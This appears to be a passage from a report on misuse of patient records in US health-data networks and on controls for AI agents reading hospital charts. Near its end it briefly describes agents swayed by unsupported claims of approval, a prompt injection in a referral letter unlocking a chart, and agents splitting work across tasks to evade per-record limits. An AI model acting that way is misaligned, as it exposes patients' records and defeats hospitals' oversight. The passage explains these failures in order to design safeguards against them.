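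The plaintiffs also allege personal ties between the companies. In October 2024, Carequality barred a firm called Integritort for a year, after Epic complained that it was using records for purposes other than treatment. According to Healthcare Dive, the plaintiffs allege that Mammoth, a company co-founded by Integritort's former chief executive, began requesting records through Health Gorilla the same month. The complaint also says that on 8 January Health Gorilla supplied a statement, purportedly sworn by RavillaMed's owner, denying any business arrangement with LlamaLab. The plaintiffs say he is married to LlamaLab's director of patient records and automation.

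A ban on a company has little effect if its managers can return under another name, so an intermediary has good reason to check new applicants for ties to the people behind banned companies. A shared founder or a marriage doesn't prove misuse, and people do start new companies when old ones close.

Combining signals should help, though less than it would if the signals were independent. Suppose 5% of honest organisations request unusually many records, 5% return few records, and 5% have a website with little content. If these signals were independent, only about three of 25,000 honest organisations would have all three. But a new telehealth company might have all three simply because it is new. The combination is a good reason to investigate, but not to assume fraud.

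Investigators can ask for evidence that a fraudulent company would find harder to produce. An intermediary could choose 50 of RavillaMed's patients at random and request an appointment record or a clinician's note for each. It could also contact some of them directly. Forged notes might pass the first check, but if a patient had never heard of the company, that would be strong evidence against it.

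### Judging requests or requesters

The base-rate problem from intrusion detection applies strongly to these networks. Even if all 300,000 disputed records had moved in one month, each in its own exchange, they would have made up only about one in 3,300 of that month's exchanges. A monitor that judged each exchange separately with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about a million false alerts a month.

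If a monitor instead judged the 25,000 organisations on TEFCA at the same false-positive rate, it would raise about 25 false alerts, which staff could investigate. The plaintiffs' main signals also all describe organisations. No single request for Okafor's chart can show whether the requester returns records or treats anyone.

Judging organisations by their patterns of requests takes time, and the network keeps releasing records while those patterns form. This method also misses a few hundred improper requests by one employee of a large, honest organisation, because they barely change the total.

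### How long the requests ran

GuardDog's admission covers the longest period. Its predecessor had been passing records to law firms since 2022, and GuardDog did the same from its start in 2024, so the practice ran for well over a year and possibly for more than three. Mammoth allegedly began in October 2024.

Health Gorilla told The HIPAA Journal in January 2026 that Epic had raised concerns about four organisations three months earlier, around October 2025. Health Gorilla did not name them. If Mammoth was one of the four, about a year passed between its first requests and the time Epic raised concerns.

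Hospitals learned of the possible misuse even later. Epic told Mosaic about it on about 13 January, the day the lawsuit became public. UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, published a notice in March and also credited Epic with telling it. Neither Mosaic's notice nor UPMC's mentions an alert from the hospital's own monitoring. The example shows how much both systems relied on others to look for patterns, though it isn't a fair test of hospital monitoring, because both took part in networks designed to answer treatment requests without review.

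The delay also allowed misuse to move between organisations. According to The HIPAA Journal, the plaintiffs allege that GuardDog's predecessor stopped using Carequality after others questioned its links to law firms, and that large numbers of requests then began under SelfRx's name. SelfRx's later declaration casts doubt on who sent them. Whoever did, an alarm that monitored only the first organisation's request volume would have shown a drop that looked like success.

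### Who checks the requesters

Health Gorilla, the intermediary, and Epic, the EHR vendor, both have commercial interests in the dispute. Health Gorilla makes money by connecting clients to records, and the plaintiffs accuse intermediaries of vetting poorly to protect their transaction volume. Epic can see traffic across thousands of hospitals, but it also runs a competing network and sells competing products. Health Gorilla and LlamaLab both describe the lawsuit as an attempt to suppress competition.

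An earlier dispute raised the same difficulty. Integritort had reached Carequality as a client of Particle Health, a startup that supplies medical records to other companies. Particle sued Epic in September 2024, alleging that Epic had cut off dozens of Particle's customers to limit competition. A year later, a federal judge let four of the nine claims proceed, including three under antitrust law, and dismissed the rest, according to MedTech Dive.

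Both companies claimed success. In *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* (Becker's Hospital Review), Epic's spokesperson quoted the court as calling Carequality's decision to impose a corrective plan on Particle "entirely reasonable." Particle's chief executive stressed that the core monopoly claims had survived. The two positions are compatible, since a vendor can be right about a suspicious client and also use its control of records to hurt a competitor.

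Keeler describes a further problem with organisations that treat patients but also have other uses for their records. An insurer that owns clinics, for example, might request a chart for an appointment and later use it to set payments. A monitor that only checked whether treatment took place would allow that request. By contrast, the plaintiffs allege that the defendants provided no treatment at all.

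An independent reviewer would reduce the conflict of interest. In June, the federal health IT regulator awarded a new contract to oversee TEFCA's data-sharing rules (Olsen, 2026, *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*). Keeler argued in January that if the allegations are true, the networks also need significant technical changes, because lawsuits alone won't fix the weakness.

### The same signals for an agent inside a hospital

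An AI agent with valid permissions resembles the accused companies in that the system answers each request because the requester has the right status. The comparison is weaker for the evidence of misuse.

| Signal in the lawsuit | Would a hospital have it for its own agent? | Does it depend on what happens after the reading? |
|---|---|---|
| High volume | Yes, in the access log | No |
| Few records returned | Partly, by comparing charts opened with work produced | Yes |
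| Returned documents with no clinical value | Yes, if someone reviews what the agent writes | Yes |
| Shell companies and doubtful provider numbers | Rarely, since the hospital approves the agent itself | No |
| A new requester appears when another loses access | Yes, if the log links accounts to their owners | No |
| Records reach law firms | Only if someone traces data that leave the hospital | Yes |

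Volume is the easiest warning sign to apply to AI agents, but it needs different thresholds. An agent reading two records a second, the rate assumed earlier, could get through RavillaMed's alleged August total in less than two and a half hours. That volume would be alarming for an agent answering one doctor's question but normal for one compiling a hospital-wide quality report.

The ratio of reading to useful output could mislead a hospital. In the earlier example, an agent opened 4,000 complete charts to find overdue blood tests. If it listed 400 patients, it opened ten charts for each one. An agent searching the same charts for undiagnosed kidney disease might list only 20 patients, or one for every 200 charts. The second agent would have the worse ratio, even though it needed to read the notes and the first did not.

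Useless documents are a sign of concealment, so they would be relevant mainly where a person or an attacker was directing the agent. A clerk who sold records might have an agent write a pointless summary of every chart it opened, to make the access look like legitimate work. There is no reason to expect such documents from an agent that reads too much by accident.

The hospital is clearly better placed than the networks to identify who is making a request, because it creates the service accounts. It can give each agent a named owner and require each request to include the name of the person who asked. That would prevent much of the confusion over SelfRx. It would also let the hospital notice when someone whose agent lost access to certain charts starts opening them through another account.

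A hospital can also run the appointment-list check described earlier on its own agents to test whether care took place, without waiting to see where the data go. Mosaic could not do this because it had no access to RavillaMed's appointment book.

None of this would settle whether the agent needed a patient's whole chart for a genuine visit, and neither would the later use of the data. GuardDog's claim of treatment could be shown to be false because its records ended up with law firms. But an agent that opens twenty years of notes to find the date of one blood test may send none of them elsewhere, and the doctor still gets the right date.

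## What must be logged, and what agent access needs in addition

When an agent opens twenty years of notes to find one date, the hospital can discover this only if it logged the access in enough detail and someone reviewed the log. US law requires hospitals to keep logs and review them regularly, but lets them decide what each entry contains.

### What HIPAA's Security Rule requires

HIPAA's Security Rule, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR) as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, covers electronic PHI. It applies to business associates as well as to hospitals and insurers, so a company that hosts an agent must follow it too. Its audit controls standard requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. A separate provision requires procedures for regularly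 reviewing records such as audit logs and access reports.

Neither provision specifies what a log entry must contain, how often logs must be reviewed or what share of entries someone must read. Organisations may consider their size, costs, technical resources and risks when choosing their measures. A small clinic might comply by checking a sample of entries each month, and a hospital might comply by running software over every entry each night.

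Under the rule, a hospital may give access only to "persons or software programs" to which it has granted rights, and must assign a unique name or number for tracking each user's identity. But the rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", so it is debatable whether an agent needs its own identifier when it works through Dr Shah's session. HHS (2017) cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, for the view that audit trails should cover the activity of application processes as well as users, which is a good reason to record the agent separately.

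Business associates must also report security incidents to the hospital. The rule defines an incident as attempted or successful *unauthorised* access, use or disclosure, or interference with a system. If an agent with valid permissions reads 4,000 complete charts, a vendor could reasonably conclude that no incident occurred. A hospital that wants such cases reported should therefore require it in the contract.

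### Enforcement cases

Memorial Healthcare System in Florida shows what can happen when nobody reviews the log. According to HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017), someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice every day from April 2011 to April 2012, accessing the data of 80,000 people, or about 220 new people a day. Memorial had identified the lack of regular review as a risk in several of its own analyses between 2007 and 2012. A daily comparison of active logins with staff lists would have caught this without a model of normal behaviour, provided the practice had reported that the employee had left.

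At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, an employee stole the data of 12,517 patients in 2013 and sold it to an identity theft ring. HHS (2024) reported that the hospital learned of this only in May 2015, when police told it of evidence that someone had stolen one patient's information. Montefiore paid $4.75 million. This case is less clear-cut than Memorial's, because HHS found that Montefiore lacked procedures for recording activity as well as for examining it. JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Largest Civil Monetary Penalty Imposed Since 2021* also lists a failure to review logs regularly. If the employee spread the thefts evenly over the six months, they came to about 70 patients a day, close to the 60 charts a shift assumed earlier for an ordinary user, so an alarm based on volume alone might have missed them.

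The newest of the three settlements is the most relevant to agents. In 2018 a patient of BayCare Health System in Florida complained that a stranger had contacted her with photographs of her printed records and a video of someone scrolling through her records on a screen. HHS (2025) traced the access to the credentials of a former non-clinical worker at a doctor's practice that shared patients with BayCare. BayCare settled for $800,000 without admitting liability.

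HHS again cited the lack of regular log review, but its agreement with BayCare also cites a failure to authorise access in line with the minimum necessary standard. A hospital that gives an agent's service account access to every chart could face the same objection about access, even if it reviews the log diligently.

### The amendments proposed in January 2025

In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (Federal Register, 2025), HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule. The current rule makes some measures, such as encryption, "addressable", so an organisation can use an alternative, or in some cases nothing, if it documents why the measure would not be reasonable. The proposed rule would require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions, as well as vulnerability scans every six months and penetration tests every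 year.

Ankura's *Proposed Changes To HIPAA Security Rule* (2025), a consultancy's summary, also lists a requirement to give notice within 24 hours when a worker's access changes. That could have helped at Memorial and BayCare, where logins still worked after the jobs they were issued for had ended.

Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* explains that HHS's proposal would require hospitals to keep a technology inventory that includes any AI software interacting with electronic PHI. According to Ankura, hospitals' risk analyses should consider how much PHI each AI tool accesses, what type of PHI it accesses and who receives the output, and the proposal refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. HHS put its main discussion of AI in a request for information, alongside quantum computing and virtual reality. An inventory would help a hospital find agents that a department had connected without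 telling the security team, but it would not show which charts those agents opened, because it lists systems rather than individual accesses.

The proposal is still pending, and HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule remains in effect in the meantime. HHS had planned to finish the proposal in May 2026 but postponed it to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) notes pressure to go further since the 2024 ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare.

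### Records in personal health apps

HHS published a separate final change to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. When a patient asks for her records through a personal health app, a provider that can send them in that form must do so, even if HIPAA doesn't cover the app. The provider's HIPAA responsibility for that copy generally ends once the records arrive (National Law Review, 2026). HHS declined to limit the rule to apps that meet particular privacy or security standards. Providers must comply with most of the changes by July 2027.

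An app qualifies only if its information is managed by or primarily for the patient, according to a definition quoted in a second National Law Review (2026) article. Suppose Ruth Okafor sends her chart to such an app, and an AI agent in the app rereads the whole chart every night. The hospital's log would show one transfer at her request. The agent's nightly readings would happen outside the hospital's systems, and HIPAA's audit controls would generally not apply to them, although consumer protection laws might.

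### The European Health Data Space

The European Union is more specific about what a log must contain. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, requires EHR systems to include a logging component that records who accessed the data, which categories of data, when, and where the data came from. The component must also provide tools for analysing the log or allow outside software to analyse it. Patients will have the right to see who opened their data through the official access services for health professionals, for at least three years after each access. These duties apply from March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and from 2031 for images, laboratory results and discharge reports. The required fields include neither the task nor a separate field for software that acts on a person's behalf. One entry may also cover a group of accesses, which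 would be a poor way to log an agent that opens hundreds of charts.

### What an agent's log entry needs

Lee and colleagues recommend that access logs record each agent tool call with its purpose and task, although they did not test any logs. FHIR already has a suitable format, AuditEvent. The table shows how FHIR release 5 could record one call. In this example, Dr Shah has asked an agent whether Ruth Okafor's diabetes medication is still safe, and the agent has requested her recent kidney-function results.

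| What to record | Example entry | AuditEvent field | Does the standard have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | Medication-review agent, version 3.2 | `agent.who` | Yes |
| The person or process it acts for | Dr Shah | A second `agent`, marked as the requestor | Yes |
| The task | Task 7731: check medication against kidney function | `basedOn` | Yes, but not in release 4 |
| The purpose of use | Treatment | `authorization` | Yes |
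| The patient | Ruth Okafor, MRN 40817 | `patient` | Yes |
| The records requested | Kidney-function results since January | `entity.query` | Yes |
| The records returned | Three results, with dates and values | `entity.what` and `entity.detail` | Partly |
| Whether the call ran | Allowed under policy 12 | `outcome` and `agent.policy` | Yes |

Most of the fields exist, so a hospital would not need a new standard. But many US systems use release 4, which has no `basedOn` field, so they would have to list the task among the other items involved in the event. The EHR must also fill in the fields for them to be useful.

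The log needs separate entries for the agent and Dr Shah because either can be the source of a problem. If a new version of the agent starts to read whole charts for every doctor, an investigator can trace the change using the agent's identity and version number. If only Dr Shah's requests lead to charts outside her clinic, the investigator should talk to her. If no person requested a job, as may happen with one that runs overnight, the second entry should name the scheduled process, and the hospital should keep a list of who is responsible for each process.

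The purpose field is of limited use because nearly everything a doctor's agent does is for treatment. The task field is far more informative if the hospital's software, not the agent, fills it in.

The request and the reply need separate fields because a narrow request can produce a broad reply, as in AWS's prior-authorisation example. AuditEvent can link to each record a tool returned, but it has no dedicated field for the number of records or for which parts of each record the tool disclosed. Hospitals would have to put these in the general-purpose `entity.detail` field, and two vendors might do so differently.

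If the agent then requests all of Okafor's notes since 2006 and the gate refuses, that call also needs a log entry, with a failed outcome, the reason for the refusal and zero records returned. If only successful calls were logged, reviewers would miss an agent that tried fifty times to open psychiatric notes, or a badly written rule that stopped doctors from getting what they needed. AWS proposes a dashboard that tracks refusals, the volume of tool calls and the number of times a person rejects an agent's action, with alerts for unusual changes. AWS has not published results for this design.

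The log also needs protection. AWS proposes storing it for six years in a form that even an administrator with full rights cannot alter. AWS also proposes masking PHI, which makes sense for the prompts and replies in trace logs. But if masking removed the patient's record number from an access log, an auditor could not tell whether 200 entries concern one patient or 200. A hospital could replace each record number with a code that stays the same across entries and store the key separately.

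### Permissions that expire with the task

Better logs make over-reading easier to find afterwards. Hospitals can also limit how much an agent is able to read, starting with its permissions.

An agent usually proves that it may access data by attaching a token, a short piece of signed data, to each request. SMART on FHIR, a companion standard for authorising apps, allows a token to cover only one patient and one kind of data, such as laboratory results. For Dr Shah's question, the hospital's software could issue a token for Okafor's laboratory results and medication list, then revoke it when the agent delivers the answer. Someone who stole a token valid for the whole hospital for an hour could use an agent to open 7,200 records at two per second, whereas the narrow token would expose only part of one chart.

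AWS's proposed limits on tools, fields and records follow the same principle. Lee and colleagues advise hospitals not to give an agent the identifier tool for tasks that never need it. In their experiment, a fixed rule stopped every unnecessary call. This is the closest evidence on expiring permissions, but it is weak evidence for a working hospital because the rule relied on the researchers' own labels.

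A permission that is too narrow can cause clinical harm. Suppose the token does not cover notes, and a note from last week records that Okafor stopped taking the drug because it made her ill. The agent might then report that the dose is safe without mentioning the reaction. This could lead Dr Shah to write a wrong prescription, whereas seeing that the agent had been refused access would delay her by a minute. The software around the agent should therefore add to the answer a list of what the agent could not open, because the model might omit it.

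### Limits on records per task

A counter between the agent and the EHR can stop a task once the agent has accessed the records of a set number of patients. Unlike an alarm, it doesn't need anyone to be awake to respond. In an earlier example, an agent read 43,200 records overnight before staff stopped it. If each record belonged to a different patient, a limit of 300 patients would have stopped it after two and a half minutes.

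The nightly summary job opens 200 charts on average. By the earlier calculation, a limit of 260 would wrongly stop it about once in two years. A hospital that ran 500 such jobs every night would see about two wrongful stops every three nights, so someone has to be available to deal with them. For this job, a limit based on the appointment list would be better than one based on the average, because it would rise when the clinics are busy.

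An agent or an attacker could get around the limit on patients per task by starting more tasks. A hundred tasks with a limit of 300 patients each could reach 30,000 patients. The hospital therefore also needs a limit for each person who starts tasks and one for all agents together. These limits do not prevent unnecessary reading within a patient's chart, so the hospital must also limit the kinds of data the agent may open.

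Limits on request rates are routine in other software, but no one seems to have published measurements of how well per-task limits reduce over-reading of patient records, or how often they interrupt care. The worst errors would probably involve urgent searches. If a manufacturer recalled a drug that 2,000 of the hospital's patients take, and the limit stopped the agent after 300, a pharmacist who mistook the partial list for a complete one would fail to warn 1,700 people. It would be safer for the software to pause the task, show that the list is incomplete and ask the pharmacist to approve reading the rest.

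### Separate accounts for separate tasks

A hospital can give each kind of agent job its own service account. The account name then identifies the job, even if the EHR's log has no field for the task. This would be the easiest improvement for many hospitals because it requires no change to the log format. Separate accounts also give each job its own baseline of normal behaviour, so monitoring can detect smaller excesses.

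The evidence for this is mostly the earlier calculation for a pooled account, which assumed that tasks vary independently. Giving each kind of job its own account also does not distinguish between two doctors who use the same job, so the log must still include the name of the person who made the request.

More accounts mean more credentials to manage. At both Memorial and BayCare, someone used a login whose owner had left, and a hospital with 300 agent accounts could easily forget to close one when it retires an agent. It would help if each account expired automatically unless a named person renewed it every few months. But expiry can also wrongly block an agent that is still needed. If the account of the agent that checks for drug interactions lapses over a weekend, the checks stop, and doctors who rely on them may not notice. That failure would affect only one job, whereas suspending a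 shared account would stop every agent in the hospital.

### Decoy records

A decoy is a fictitious patient record that no legitimate task should open, so any access raises an alarm. Security teams have long used decoy files and servers in the same way. If an agent opens charts at random, the chance that it hits at least one decoy is:

1 − (1 − share of all charts opened)^(number of decoys)

For a hospital with 100,000 charts, this gives:

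| Charts opened at random | With 10 decoys | With 100 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 400 | 4% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 34% | 98% |

Decoys could therefore be good at catching an intruder, or a hijacked agent, that copies charts indiscriminately. They are much worse at catching an agent that reads too much for a genuine task, because it doesn't choose charts at random. When Dr Shah's agent opens 4,000 complete charts to find overdue blood tests, it takes them from her patient list. A decoy outside that list will never trigger an alarm, while one on the list will trigger it even if the agent queries only the date field it needs, unless the alarm responds only to opening the full chart.

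Jobs that legitimately cover every patient, such as backups and quality reports, would set off every decoy each time they ran. The hospital would have to exempt the accounts that run them, and an intruder who took over one of those accounts could read everything without triggering an alarm.

The canaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment only marked test data, so the results are not evidence that decoys would work in a live EHR. No published study appears to have tested decoys against AI agents in hospitals.

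A decoy alarm does not block access by itself. If the hospital suspends the agent automatically whenever the alarm goes off, one nurse who mistypes a name could shut down an agent that her whole ward is using. Fictitious patients also create a clinical risk, because a nurse might pick a decoy with a common name from the search results and record a real patient's allergy there. The decoys need names that no real patient is likely to have, and reports on bed use or infection rates must exclude the decoys.

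### Human release of bulk exports

The last measure applies when an agent is about to send out many records. The software holds the file the agent has prepared until a person approves the transfer. In FHIR's bulk export, the server first prepares the files and the requester then collects them, so a hospital could require approval between the two steps.

The person who approves an export needs to see the task, the recipient, the number of patients and the kinds of data. A request to export 4,000 complete charts to find overdue blood tests would look wrong to most clinicians, even though the agent had permission to open each chart. But if the agent read all 4,000 charts and exported only a list of 400 names, the request would look reasonable, because export approval limits what leaves the hospital and does not show how much the agent read.

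AWS has agents pause before approvals, denials and submissions. A hospital that adopted this practice would have to add bulk exports to the list. AWS also has users approve an agent's actions before they run, and presents the record of those approvals as the evidence that §164.508 of HIPAA requires. However, that section concerns written authorisation by the patient, which a caseworker's approval cannot replace.

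No test results are available for requiring a person to approve agents' exports. People who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, so the hospital should keep the number small, perhaps by pre-approving the monthly file for a disease registry as long as its size and contents stay the same. The main clinical risk is delay. If a public health department needs contact details for 600 patients exposed to measles, and the only person who can release the file is away until Monday, some patients may miss the few days in which vaccination can still prevent illness. The hospital therefore needs someone on call who can approve exports. Sending one patient's records to the hospital that is about to treat her should not require this approval.

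### When a block is wrong

The Security Rule already requires a procedure for obtaining necessary PHI in an emergency, so a hospital needs a way to get that PHI when its agent controls refuse a request. Lee and colleagues argue that every refusal needs an override that the software logs and for which someone takes responsibility. They warn that without one, people may find ways around the control. A doctor whose agent keeps refusing could open the chart herself and paste it into an unapproved chatbot, which would be worse for privacy than the blocked call.

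The override has to come from Dr Shah, not from text the agent has read. In the silent-access experiment, an unsupported claim of approval often swayed three of the models. If a sentence in the conversation could unlock a chart, a prompt injection in a referral letter could too. Dr Shah should confirm the override on a separate screen, under her own login, for a named patient and a limited time.

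Privacy staff would then review the overrides. If doctors override the same rule for the same task every day, the list of data allowed for that task is probably too short, and the hospital should correct it before doctors start confirming overrides without reading them.
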